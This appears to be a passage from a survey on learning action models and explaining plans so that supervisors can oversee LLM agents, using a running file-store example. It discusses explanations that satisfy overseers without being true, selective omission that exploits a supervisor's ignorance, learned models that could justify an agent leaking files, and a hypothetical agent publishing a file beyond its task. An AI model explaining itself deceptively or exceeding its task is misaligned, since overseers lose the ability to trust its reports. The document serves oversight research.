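In experiments on 12 standard domains, lifted SAM recovered the true model from one recorded plan in 11 domains and needed two plans in the other, Parking. FAMA also recovered every model but usually needed more data. In the largest Floortile problem, for example, FAMA used 52 recorded steps and SAM used 16.

The simple lifted version assumes that an action never takes the same object for two parameters. If a command takes the report for both of its file parameters and the report becomes public, the log does not show which parameter the effect belongs to. An extended version handles such cases, but its model can be exponentially larger.

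Gaps in the log raise the requirement further. In *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, Le, Juba and Stern (2024) use a fact only if the log shows its value both before and after an action. Suppose the log shows that a file had no back-up before its approval, but not whether it had one afterwards. Approval evidently does not need a back-up, but it might create one. Dropping a back-up precondition without evidence about that effect could make the model predict the wrong state.

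Le and colleagues' bound divides the usual one by η, the minimum probability that the log shows both values when they matter. If each value appears half the time, independently, η is 0.25 and the lifted office store needs 2,349 plans instead of 588. If the log never shows whether files are small, no safe model can allow any action. They also present a stronger method that can record, for example, that one of two actions must have created a back-up, but its output requires a special kind of planner.

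Conditional effects are even harder to learn. For example, the publish action might delete the back-up of any file that is not small. Mordoch and colleagues show that the number of plans needed can grow exponentially with n, the number of facts in such a condition. For a store with only one file, their bound is about 7,600 plans when n = 1 and about 39,700 when n = 2.

They also prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable for any safe learner. If no run in the log contains a particular combination of n facts, the action could have a side effect that only this combination triggers, so a safe model must rule out the action when those facts hold. This is a serious obstacle for ordinary software, where a command's effect often depends on several settings at once.

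Numbers bring a similar difficulty. If the log gave each file's size in megabytes, and size were an action's only numeric variable, the basic method in *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) would need to observe the action with at least two different sizes before allowing it. An improved version needs only one observation.

When outcomes are random, no model can guarantee that a plan will work every time. Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, guarantee a success rate at least almost as high as that of the logged behaviour. They assume that an action changes different parts of the state independently. Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, drop this assumption but require each action to have only a small number of possible sets of effects. These guarantees are closer to what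 a description of an LLM agent would need, but they are weaker.

### Optimistic and pessimistic models

Aineto and Scala's algorithm, VSLAM, represents all the models that fit the log by storing only the most pessimistic and the most optimistic ones. The pessimistic model is the one SAM learns. The optimistic model allows an action whenever any model that fits the log allows it, so it includes every plan that would work, though many of its plans may fail. VSLAM also learns from failed actions, which SAM does not use.

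In the office store, the pessimistic list for publish contains four preconditions: the file must be small, approved, backed up and not public. The optimistic list is empty before any failures. Agent B then tries to publish the report, which is small, approved and not public but has no back-up, and receives an error. Having a back-up is the only precondition on the pessimistic list that the report didn't meet, so it must be a true precondition, and VSLAM adds it to the optimistic list. VSLAM would add approved(f) in the same way after a failed attempt to publish a file that lacked only approval.

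The overseer now knows that publish works for any small, approved, backed-up and private file, and that it fails without approval or a back-up. The two lists differ on whether the file has to be small and whether it has to be private, so these questions are still open. One attempt to publish a large file that meets the other conditions would show whether size matters. If a failed attempt had several conditions missing, VSLAM would keep several optimistic lists until further evidence showed which was correct.

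When the two models become identical, VSLAM has found the true one. If no model fits, either the log contains errors or the true model has a form that the method cannot express. For example, no model would fit if publish succeeded on one file but failed on another in the same condition because of a network fault.

Aineto and Scala tested both models on four standard domains. The optimistic model was generally more accurate early in learning, but the pessimistic one often overtook it later. For oversight, the optimistic model seems at least as important as the pessimistic one, because any result that is unreachable in it is also unreachable in the true model. Researchers have since built both kinds of model for LLM agents.

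### The 2025 benchmark

In 2025, Stern, Lamanna and colleagues, in *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms*, compared SAM with three methods that offer no such guarantee: OffLAM, its relative NOLAM, which can handle errors in the log, and the neural method ROSAME. The researchers include developers of all four. They used 20 standard domains, with ten error-free training records for each, and measured three things:

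- Syntactic similarity compares the text of the learned model with that of the true model. Precision is the share of learned preconditions that are correct, and recall is the share of true preconditions that the method found.
- Predictive power concerns individual actions in test states. Applicability recall, for example, is the share of possible actions that the model allows.
- Problem-solving ability is the share of up to ten test problems per domain that a planner solves with the learned model. The false-plan ratio is the share for which it returns a plan that fails.

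Averaged over the 20 domains, the published results are as follows:

| Method | Precondition precision | Precondition recall | Applicability recall | Problems solved | False plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffLAM | 92% | 99% | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| SAM | 61% | 98% | 89% | 80% | 0% |
| NOLAM | 54% | 98% | 89% | 75% | 5% |
| ROSAME | 85% | 91% | 90% | 54% | 17% |

SAM never produced a false plan, as the theory predicts, but it solved no problems in two domains. Stern and colleagues attribute this mainly to unnecessary negative preconditions, such as "not public" in the office store. OffLAM assumes that there are no negative preconditions, which was true in all 20 domains but would not be everywhere. ROSAME's results may understate its abilities, because it is designed for noisy data and the researchers did not tune it.

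Long lists of preconditions can also slow a planner down. In *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026), a planner solved some tasks when the model had minimal preconditions but timed out on them when the same model had safe preconditions.

A learned model's similarity to the true model was a poor guide to its usefulness. In Goldminer, only 39% of SAM's preconditions were correct, yet its model solved every problem. OffLAM's model was much closer to the true one, with 80% precision and 98% recall, but every plan it produced failed. One of the negative effects never appeared in the training records, so both algorithms left it out. SAM, however, kept a matching precondition, as it kept small(f) in the compression example.

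The office store shows how this can happen. The safe definition of publish has four preconditions, two of them correct, so its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%. A definition that requires only approval has 100% precision and 50% recall. Both have an F1 score, the usual combined measure, of 0.67. But for a small file with neither approval nor a back-up, the safe definition leads to a plan that works, while under the other definition the shortest plan appears to be approve followed by publish, which fails because the back-up is missing.

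Planners tend to find such errors because a missing precondition makes a goal look easier to reach. A model that predicts recorded states well may therefore do badly once a planner uses it, as Stern and colleagues warn. Measuring syntactic similarity also requires a true model for comparison, which the overseer of a real agent would rarely have. The other measures require only a way to try actions and observe the results.

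## Explaining a plan by correcting the human's model: model reconciliation since 2017

An accurate model of an agent is of little help to an overseer who has a different model in mind. For example, a supervisor who believes that publishing the report requires only approval will wonder why the agent backs it up between approving and publishing it.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argue that plans often puzzle people because they judge the plan by a different model from the one that produced it. Earlier planners mostly explained a plan in terms of their own model, which the paper calls a "soliloquy". That may suit an engineer debugging the planner, but it does not help someone whose model of the task is wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues propose model reconciliation, which means finding the differences between the two models that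 make the plan look odd and correcting those in the person's model.

Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Someone steering the robot may think tucking the arm wastes time, skip it, and tip the robot over.

### The formal problem

M_A is the agent's model, and M_H is what the human believes that model to be. Each includes the actions, costs, start state and goal. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, or infinity if π does not reach the goal in M. C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M.

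A model reconciliation problem consists of the two models and a plan π that is optimal for the agent, so that C(π, M_A) = C\*(M_A). A complete explanation is a set of edits that turns M_H into a new model M′ in which the plan is optimal too:

C(π, M′) = C\*(M′)

Each edit adds or removes one entry, such as "publish has the precondition backed-up". An edit may add only entries that M_A contains and remove only entries that M_A lacks, so every edit is true according to the agent's model.

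Every action in the file store has a cost of 1. The three-step plan already works in the supervisor's model, where the back-up is unnecessary but harmless. It looks odd because its cost is 3 and the supervisor can see a plan with a cost of 2, approve followed by publish. Adding backed-up(f) to the preconditions of publish rules out the shorter plan and makes the three-step plan the lowest-cost one, so this single edit is a complete explanation. The edit also applies to the ledger and every other file, because it changes the lifted definition of publish.

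### Short explanations and lasting ones

Now suppose that the supervisor has two more false beliefs. They think that approve works only on files that a manager has signed off, and that a manager has signed off the report. In fact approve has no precondition and nobody has signed anything. M_A and M_H now differ in three places, and Chakraborti and colleagues' four kinds of explanation give different results:

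| Explanation | What it contains | Edits for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference between the models | All three |
| Plan patch | Every difference about the actions in the plan | Publish needs a back-up; approve does not need a sign-off |
| Minimally complete | The fewest edits that make the plan optimal | Publish needs a back-up |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest edits that keep the plan optimal whatever else the person learns about M_A | Publish needs a back-up; approve does not need a sign-off |

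The minimally complete explanation satisfies the supervisor for now. If they later discover that no manager signed the report, the plan will look impossible, because they still believe that approve requires a sign-off. The minimally monotonic explanation prevents this by also correcting that belief.

For oversight, the second edit is probably more important because it tells the supervisor that the agent can approve files on its own. The shortest explanation omits it because the supervisor doesn't need it to make sense of this plan. A plan patch includes it here, but in general a patch can contain irrelevant details and still fail to make the plan optimal in the supervisor's model, since that model may be wrong about an action that is not in the plan.

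To find a minimally complete explanation, the algorithm starts from the human's model and tries single edits, then pairs, and so on. After each change, it computes an optimal plan for the edited model, and it stops when the agent's plan is equally good. The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts from the agent's model and adds the human's errors to it. It looks for the largest set of errors for which the agent's plan stays optimal no matter which of them remain. The explanation corrects all the other errors.

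With n differences there are 2ⁿ possible models, and checking each one means solving a planning problem. Chakraborti and colleagues tested the algorithms on three standard domains, deleting random parts of the action definitions to create the human's model. In two of the domains, the models differed in ten places, and minimally complete explanations needed only one to three edits. In the third, Logistics, the models differed in five places, and the explanations needed four or five edits. In BlocksWorld, a block-stacking domain, the search took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and from 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten. A faster version replaces the optimality check with simpler tests, but it can stop too early.

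### How people responded

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in two studies, reported in a follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Both studies used a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which a robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map and its human commander outside has an old one.

In the first study, 22 participants played the robot's part, each explaining 12 routes to a teammate by marking corrections on the teammate's map. Twelve participants only had to show that the route was correct and optimal, and most of them tended to mark every difference. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. In both groups, more people thought map corrections were necessary than thought they were sufficient. Some added written notes comparing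 the route's cost with that of the alternatives.

In the second study, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether each of 12 routes was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked for explanations were "overwhelmingly" able to make the right choice, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

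These results are encouraging but limited. Everyone could ask for explanations, so the study does not show how well people would have done without them. The researchers knew exactly what was on each participant's map, and the models differed only in the map, not in the actions or the goal. Participants were told they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, but none of the routes were impossible. The study therefore shows that explanations can help people accept good plans, but an overseer also needs to reject bad ones, and more trust would not help with that.

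The robot could also avoid explaining itself by doing what the commander expected. Its own best routes had an average plan cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 map corrections. Routes that already looked optimal on the commander's map needed no corrections but had a plan cost of 16, and compromise routes had a plan cost of 8.5 with one correction.

### When nobody knows the human's model

The 2017 algorithms need the human's model in PDDL, but a supervisor's beliefs are not written in PDDL. Researchers have since tried listing the models the person might have, learning from other people's reactions, and talking to the person.

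In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues mark each model entry that the human may or may not believe. Ten uncertain entries give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible human models. A "conformant" explanation is one set of edits that makes the plan optimal in all of them. The algorithm needs to check only two models for each candidate explanation. The most permissive model includes every uncertain effect that adds a fact and leaves out every uncertain precondition and deletion. The most restrictive model does the opposite. If the plan is optimal in the permissive model and still runs in the restrictive one, it is optimal in every model between them.

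A conformant explanation may tell people things they already know. The system can ask the supervisor questions instead, and may not need to explain anything if the supervisor already knows that publish needs a back-up. But Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a system could also use the answers to keep its explanation short by taking advantage of the supervisor's ignorance, which might amount to lying by omission. For example, if the supervisor replies that a manager has signed off the report, the system can explain the back-up and never mention that the agent approves files itself.

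The method in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) doesn't need an explicit model of the human. It learns from people's feedback to predict whether a step will make sense to someone who has been told certain facts about the agent's model. It can then search for a minimal set of facts that should make every step understandable. This assumes that the next user resembles the people who gave the feedback.

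Model reconciliation also changes what counts as a good explanation. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) warn that explanations produced this way may satisfy users without being true. The version in Sreedharan and colleagues' book guards against outright falsehood by drawing every message from the agent's model. But the system still chooses messages because they stop people from being puzzled, even though an overseer may have good reason to be puzzled.

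Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, object both to assuming that the agent knows the human's model and to giving the whole explanation at once. In their framework, the person asks about a decision and the agent gives an argument for it. Either side can then counter the other's arguments, and the person can keep asking questions until they have no more. A supervisor might object that the memo went out yesterday without a back-up, and learn that there was one from last week. The dialogue ends when the person understands the agent's reasons, even if they still disagree with the decision. Understanding seems a better aim for oversight than persuasion.

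A dialogue can also provide evidence about what the person believes. Persona, the method in Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh's *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025), starts with equal probabilities for all the possible sets of beliefs and updates them after each argument. It also accounts for how people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Suppose the supervisor has 0.6 confidence in the argument that publishing needs a back-up. With one typical setting, Persona converts 0.6 to about 0.67. If two of four possible sets of beliefs agree with the argument, their probabilities rise from 0.25 to about 0.335 each, and the other two fall to about 0.165.

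Tang and colleagues tested Persona on dialogues from 184 participants, who talked with an AI assistant about a fictional venue for a company event. They report that it outperformed earlier methods based on argumentation. However, the participants chose their counterarguments from three options, and the method assumes that both sides use the same vocabulary. Both conditions make the task easier than it would be with a supervisor who types freely.

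### People are not optimal planners

Model reconciliation assumes that someone with the right model will recognise the best plan. In the second map study, when the route was optimal on participants' own map, they still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring system, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of working out the best route.

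One response is to compare the plan only with the alternatives the person has in mind, which leads to contrastive "why not" questions. Another is to simplify the model before explaining it. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that nobody can yet model human reasoning well enough to predict how much effort an explanation will take. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) describes a more modest aid, COMPASS, which estimates a user's cognitive state and adapts the wording of LLM-generated explanations to it, without changing how the planner works.

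*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans at all. Optimal planning is undecidable in hybrid systems, which combine discrete steps with continuous change, so no algorithm can perform the optimality test in every case.

### When either side may be wrong

So far, all the corrections have gone from the agent to the human. A supervisor who knows that the back-up server is down would want to correct the agent instead.

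Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose a two-way method that does not assume either side is right. When a person interrupts the robot or does something it did not predict, an LLM uses what the person says to infer which side lacks which facts. The robot then either updates its PDDL model or tells the person what they are missing and asks them to repeat it back. The paper describes a planned experiment about hosting a dinner party but reports no results. Each side would start with correct but incomplete information, so the experiment would not test what happens when someone is wrong.

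Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, do report results. They built their system for a robot arm on a wheelchair, which helps people with severe motor impairments in daily life. When a user asks why the robot cannot do something, an LLM compares the question with the robot's explicit records:

1. It checks whether the robot knows this kind of object at all.
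2. It checks whether the action is in fact available.
3. It checks whether the robot has located the object in the room.
4. It looks for an unmet precondition, and if there is none, it concludes that the robot has not learned the action.

The user can also correct the robot. If the robot refuses to use the microwave because its records show the door as closed, the user can reply that the door is open, and the system changes the record.

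Besch and colleagues tested the system three times on each of 40 recorded situations. It correctly explained missing objects every time and unmet preconditions 79% of the time, and 78% of its suggested fixes were correct. The same LLM without access to the robot's models did considerably worse in all three tests. One of the researchers and the LLM itself judged the answers, and the two mostly agreed. The researchers have not yet run a user study.

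Many of the errors came from names. The robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet by its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the LLM sometimes mistook for a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised the accuracy for unmet preconditions from 79% to 92%. A predicate called "p17" in the file store would probably cause the same problem.

When the user and the system disagree about whether a precondition is met, the system accepts the user's word. This is reasonable when the user can see the microwave. But a supervisor who mistakenly insists that the report has a backup would give the agent the same false belief.

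### An agent with no explicit model

In *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024) list three assumptions behind most work on model reconciliation: the agent's model is correct, the agent has access to an approximation of the human's model, and both models are deterministic. Their method relaxes the third assumption by allowing for uncertainty about the human's beliefs, and it looks for an explanation that makes the conclusion more probable without conflicting with those beliefs.

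The first assumption is the hardest to meet for an LLM agent. A planning program computes its plan from an explicit model, so the reasons for the plan can be found in that model, even if the model is wrong about the world. Besch and colleagues also depend on explicit records, since their LLM interprets the user's question but does not decide what the robot can do. An LLM agent provides nothing comparable. It could list preconditions and effects on request, but there is no guarantee that the list would match whatever produced the agent's commands.

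An overseer could instead use a correct model of the environment. In the file store, this would be enough to explain the back-up, but not why agent C published the ledger as well as the report. C took six steps where three were enough, so even a supervisor with no false beliefs about the store would find the run too long. The overseer could then conclude that the store's rules cannot explain the extra steps.

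The software could still make C's run look optimal by editing the goal to include public(ledger), which makes six steps the minimum. This explanation would be fair if the agent had understood the task to cover the whole folder but false if it had confused two file names, and the log might be identical in both cases.

A model learned from the agent's behaviour can also include preconditions that the environment does not impose. Suppose the store also has a compress command, which makes a large file small, and that agent E always approves a file, backs it up, compresses it and then publishes it. The store does not require the compression, but every file in E's log was small just before publication, so a safe learning method will list small(f) as a precondition of publish.

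A supervisor who understands the store correctly will ask why E took four steps to publish the large ledger. Model reconciliation compares the supervisor's model with the learned one and finds that a single edit, adding the precondition small(f) to publish, makes the plan optimal. The explanation is complete and as short as possible, but it replaces a true belief with a false one. The learning method has turned E's habit into a requirement, and the explanation justifies the habit by that requirement. If E habitually sent a copy of each file to an outside address, the same procedure would present the leak as a necessary step.

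The rule that every edit must agree with the agent's model cannot catch this error, because the error is in the model itself. Without that rule, the method could justify almost anything. For example, the software could explain the original three-step plan by claiming that back-up encrypts a file and that publish requires encryption. Both claims are false, but together they make the plan optimal, just as the true explanation does. Chakraborti and colleagues recognised in 2017 that dropping the rule would let a planner deceive people. For an LLM agent, nobody has a reliable M_A to enforce the rule with. A learned capability model would need independent testing for the same reason.

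Aineto and Scala's algorithm learns a pessimistic and an optimistic model, which together could reduce the danger. An explanation could assert only the preconditions found in both models and label the rest, such as small(f) here, as untested. The supervisor would still not know why E compresses files, but would have no reason to think that the store requires it.

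## Answering "why not" and summarising behaviour: explainable planning

Model reconciliation needs at least an estimate of what a person believes. Other methods can answer people's questions about a plan, or summarise an agent's behaviour, without such an estimate.

People who see a plan mostly ask about alternatives. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 participants videos of plans in three settings and collected 168 questions. All but 11 were "why" questions, and 151 were contrastive, meaning they asked why the plan did one thing rather than another. The most common question, asked 75 times, was why the plan contained a certain action at all.

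A supervisor might ask why a plan includes back-up(report). In their survey of explainable planning, Chakraborti and colleagues describe a well-known type of answer, which traces a chain of causes from the action to the goal. Back-up makes backed-up(report) true, publish requires that fact, and publish achieves the goal. This explains what the back-up is for, but not whether another plan would have worked as well.

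### Solving the problem again

To answer a "why not" question, Krarup and colleagues turn the user's alternative into a constraint φ and add it to the planning model Π. Every plan for the restricted model, Π × φ, is also a plan for Π that satisfies φ. The planner that made the original plan solves the restricted model, and a separate program checks the new plan against the original model. The user then sees both plans side by side, with colours marking actions that are new, missing or rescheduled.

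The constraint consists of ordinary predicates and effects, so it doesn't need a special planner. To force an action into the plan, the software creates a predicate such as has_done_a, makes it an effect of the action, and adds it to the goal. To keep an action out, the software can create a predicate not_done_a that is true at the start, make the action delete it, and add it to the goal.

Suppose the supervisor asks why the agent approved the report before backing it up, rather than afterwards. The new plan swaps the two steps and costs the same, so the order was arbitrary. If the supervisor asks why the agent backed up the report at all, the planner finds no plan without a back-up. This shows that the back-up is necessary, but not which rule requires it. Krarup and colleagues leave explaining such unsolvable problems to others. One approach in Chakraborti and colleagues' survey, called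 an "excuse", looks for a change to the starting facts that would make the problem solvable. Here, the excuse would be that the report had no back-up to begin with.

A new plan can also satisfy the constraint without addressing what the user wanted to know. In Krarup and colleagues' warehouse example, two robots move pallets in a plan that takes about 20 minutes. When a user asks why one of them, Tom, does not prepare a particular shelf, the new plan has Tom prepare the shelf and then never use it. When a stricter constraint requires the action to contribute to a goal, the planner returns a 29-minute plan in which Tom puts a pallet on the shelf and picks it up again.

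Krarup and colleagues also tested 840 randomly generated questions on 12 planning problems. The median extra planning time was below four seconds for each problem, but the planner failed to find a plan for 86 of the questions within the time limit, usually three minutes. These included a quarter of the questions about leaving out an action, the kind that participants had asked most often. A timeout does not prove that the alternative is impossible, so *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* adds a separate analysis to try to prove that no plan exists.

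Some of the constraints led to better plans than the original, since the planner does not guarantee the best one. In one case, the duration fell from about 256 to 171 units. A contrastive question can therefore reveal a bad plan as well as justify a good one. If the supervisor asks about agent C's six-step run, the planner will find the three-step plan, but this still does not explain why C published the ledger.

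This approach works without a model of the human, but the user and the planner must use the same names for actions, predicates and objects. The user must also ask the right question. A supervisor who wrongly believes that the approve action needs a manager's sign-off may never ask about it, and comparing plans would not correct that belief.

Comparisons also get harder as plans grow. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) warns that the new plan may differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the question, and that large plans will probably need some form of abstraction. *RADAR-X* (2020) lets the user suggest several actions at once and searches for the combinations that cannot occur together in a plan. Ten suggested actions already give 1,024 subsets to consider.

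### Which goals exclude which

Sometimes the best answer to "why not?" is a list of what the user would have to give up. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, built a tool that gives such answers. It uses plan properties, statements that are true or false of a whole plan, such as "the same truck carries packages 0 and 2". A set of properties X excludes a set Y if every plan that satisfies all of X violates at least one property in Y.

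To find these exclusions, the software computes all the minimal unsolvable goal subsets. These are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable. Suppose the agent in the file store may run only four commands, and the user wants a public report, an approved ledger and a backed-up ledger. The report takes three commands and the other two goals take one each, so achieving all three would take five. Any two of the goals fit within the limit, so the three together form a minimal unsolvable subset. If the current plan publishes the report and approves the ledger, the answer to "why is the ledger not backed up?" is that the user would have to give up either the report or the approval.

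Eifler and Hoffmann's example has five packages, two trucks with three units of fuel each, and 11 desired properties, which produce ten minimal conflicts. If a user asks why the red truck does not avoid a certain road, one answer is that packages 0 and 2 then could not travel in the same truck. The tool mentions only conflicts with properties that the current plan satisfies. Eifler and Hoffmann first tried it with six planning researchers from their own group and called the outcome encouraging.

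An exclusion is a claim about every possible plan, so it is useful to an overseer even when the agent is not a planner. In the file store, publishing the report excludes the property "the agent never runs approve". If the model of the store is right, this holds for any agent that has only these three commands and starts with an unapproved report. The overseer could see directly from this exclusion that the agent has to supply its own approval to publish the report.

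### Summarising a whole policy

The methods above explain one plan at a time. Many agents instead follow a policy, which determines the action to take in any state. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the policy is usually a neural network that people cannot read. A common remedy is to show people a small selection of the agent's behaviour, as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes.

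HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir published in 2018, selects moments when the choice of action matters most. Write Q(s, a) for the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s. The importance of the state is then the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If publishing a file is worth 10 to the agent and the worst alternative is worth −40, the importance is 50, whereas the importance is close to zero if every command is worth about the same. The summary consists of short clips around the most important states, and a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also selects for variety among the clips.

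*I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may have similar summaries but differ greatly in overall ability, if they behave alike in the most important states. The formula also relies on the agent's own value estimates, so the summary can leave out a moment that matters a great deal to the overseer but little to the agent. If agent C attaches no value to keeping the ledger private, the summary might omit the ledger's publication.

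Other summaries describe the policy more abstractly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes one that reduces a long run to "landmarks", milestones that the agent tries to reach. In the file store these might be an approved report, a backed-up report and a public report. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) groups the states in which the agent acts alike, labels each group with the features that affect the agent's choice, and draws a graph of the groups. For agent D, which backs up only small files, the graph would show that file size affects its choice, if the data include some large files.

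### Text summaries written by an LLM

An LLM can also turn a record of an agent's behaviour into a written summary. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) did this for seven agents in small grid worlds, with tasks such as unlocking a door and avoiding lava. A rule-based program described each observation and action in words. The LLM, GPT-4 Turbo, received these descriptions for 50 runs of an agent and wrote ten summaries. The software then compared the summaries numerically and picked a moderately typical one, to avoid both vague generalities and unusual details.

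Six experts, all graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning, watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. Admoni and colleagues split all the summaries into points and counted a match as one and a partial match as half. On average, the LLM's summaries covered 81% of the experts' points, and the experts accepted 82% of the LLM's points. Every expert who assessed one of the agents rejected the LLM's statement that it "frequently checks for walls". Admoni and colleagues consider such hallucinations rare, but an overseer who had only the text could not tell which points to reject.

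The larger study had 192 participants and used three agents from the door-unlocking task: one that was good at it, one that could see only nearby cells, and one that acted at random. It had two parts:

- Participants watched two minutes of one agent's behaviour, then rated a text summary and a HIGHLIGHTS video summary on seven-point scales. The text scored higher on every measure, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5% of participants preferred it for understanding the agent.
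- Participants then received either text or video summaries and had to match each one to the right agent, choosing from three short videos. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy for any of the three agents.

For the short-sighted agent, people with the text summary were significantly more confident in their answers but not significantly more accurate. Some participants praised the text for explaining why the agent acted as it did, and one believed it had revealed the agent's strategies and code. But the LLM had seen only descriptions of observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons it gave were inferences from behaviour, much like those a person might draw from the videos. People's preference for a summary is therefore weak evidence that it helps them understand the agent.

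### Testing explanations when nobody can read the agent

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that explains the choices of agents whose internals can't be read. It gives explanations in the user's own terms and tests each one first. The user proposes an alternative plan. If the plan would fail, the system names a missing precondition of the step that fails. If it would work but have a higher cost, the system explains what raises the cost.

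The user first supplies a list of concepts, such as "the skull is on the left" in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. For each concept, the researchers train a classifier, a program that decides whether the concept is true in a given state of the game. To explain a failed action, the system then takes these steps:

1. It lists every concept that was false in the state where the action failed.
2. It takes random walks from states in the original and alternative plans to collect nearby states.
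3. Whenever the action works in one of these states, it rules out the listed concepts that are false there.
4. It reports one of the remaining concepts. If none remain, it reports that the list of concepts is insufficient.

Suppose publish fails for a small, approved, private report that has no back-up. The report is already small and approved, so neither condition can explain the failure. The two false conditions are backed-up and public. Another private file was published successfully, so public is not required, which leaves backed-up as the correct answer. Because the method explains only this failure, it does not add the mistaken requirement that files be small, even if the sample contains no large files.

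The classifiers make mistakes, so the full version of the method assigns each candidate a probability instead of ruling it out after a single counterexample. The classifiers' average accuracy was 99.7% in Montezuma's Revenge and between 99.3% and 99.5% in two versions of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The system found the correct explanation in every test. Its lowest final confidence was 0.51, for a concept that was true in many states, so seeing it whenever the action worked was weak evidence. The researchers wrote the alternative plans themselves, and the games were deterministic.

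The user studies tested both preference and understanding. Nineteen of 20 participants found it more useful to be told the missing precondition than to be told only which action had failed. For costs, 16 of 20 preferred an explanation based on concepts to a list of the cost of each step. In another experiment, 48 people played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. Those who received precondition explanations finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those who saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that influence an AI agent's decisions. The completion times are better evidence than ratings because participants had to use what they had learned.

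These explanations describe the task as the agent's internal model or a simulator represents it. They can explain why an alternative fails or costs more. This also explains the agent's choice if, as Sreedharan and colleagues assume, the agent chooses well according to that model. For an LLM agent, an overseer could run the same tests in a copy of the file store. The results would show that publish needs a back-up, but not whether the agent made one for that reason.

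### An LLM between the user and the planner

In the systems of Krarup and colleagues and Eifler and Hoffmann, users choose their questions from menus or templates. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people ask in their own words. One LLM component translates the question into a formal query, and planning software computes the relevant goal conflicts and possible corrections. Another LLM component puts the result into words, and a third suggests further questions. If a parent's plan includes a child's sports match and the parent asks how to find time to cook dinner, the software finds that the two goals conflict, and the LLM generates a reply explaining that the match would have to be dropped.

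Fouilhé and colleagues compared this with a template-based version in a study of 131 people, who planned a family's afternoon. The task had 19 possible goals, each worth points, and 224 minimal conflicts between them. The 66 people who used the LLM version rated the explanations as significantly more helpful than the template group did, but their average score was not significantly different (20.8 out of a possible 27, against 20.5). As with SySLLM, people liked the conversational explanations more but did not clearly perform better with them.

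An answer's content is reliable to the extent that the planner computes it. If the LLM wrongly replies that dinner conflicts with shopping, anyone can find the mistake by comparing the reply with the computed conflict. This would remain an advantage even if the LLM were an excellent planner. But the LLM can still make errors when it interprets a question or summarises the planner's results. In a sample of 100 questions, it correctly identified the type and subject of 91. The interface shows users how it has understood their question, which should help them notice some of the mistakes. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the summaries were correct. A summary of hundreds of conflicts could also omit the one that matters most to the user, even if every statement in it were true.

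When the agent is itself an LLM, its explanation may not be based on a computed result. Suppose the supervisor asks agent C why it published the ledger, and C replies that publishing the report required it. A planner with a model of the store can show that this is false. If C replies instead that it took the request to cover the whole folder, the planner cannot check this, because it is a claim about how C interpreted the request. The supervisor could repeat the task with an instruction that names only the report and forbids changes to other files. C's explanation would be less plausible if it published the ledger again and more plausible if it did not, although in the second case C might also have confused the two file names the first time.

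## Questioning a black-box agent: active learning of its action model

Repeating agent C's task with a narrower instruction is an experiment, because the supervisor chooses the situation instead of waiting for it to occur. Experiments can also determine an action's preconditions. For example, if the agent avoids large files, its log can't show whether publish works only on small ones. To find out, the tester runs publish on a large file that already has an approval and a back-up. If the file becomes public, small(f) is not a precondition. If the store returns an error, small(f) is a precondition, because publish worked on the report, which differed only in size.

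Such a test is an intervention, meaning the tester sets a condition and observes the result. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) uses two kinds. Choosing the start state reveals an action's preconditions, and choosing which actions to run reveals their effects.

Experiments can do damage, however. The store has no command for withdrawing a publication, so an overseer would want to test the publish command in a copy of the store.

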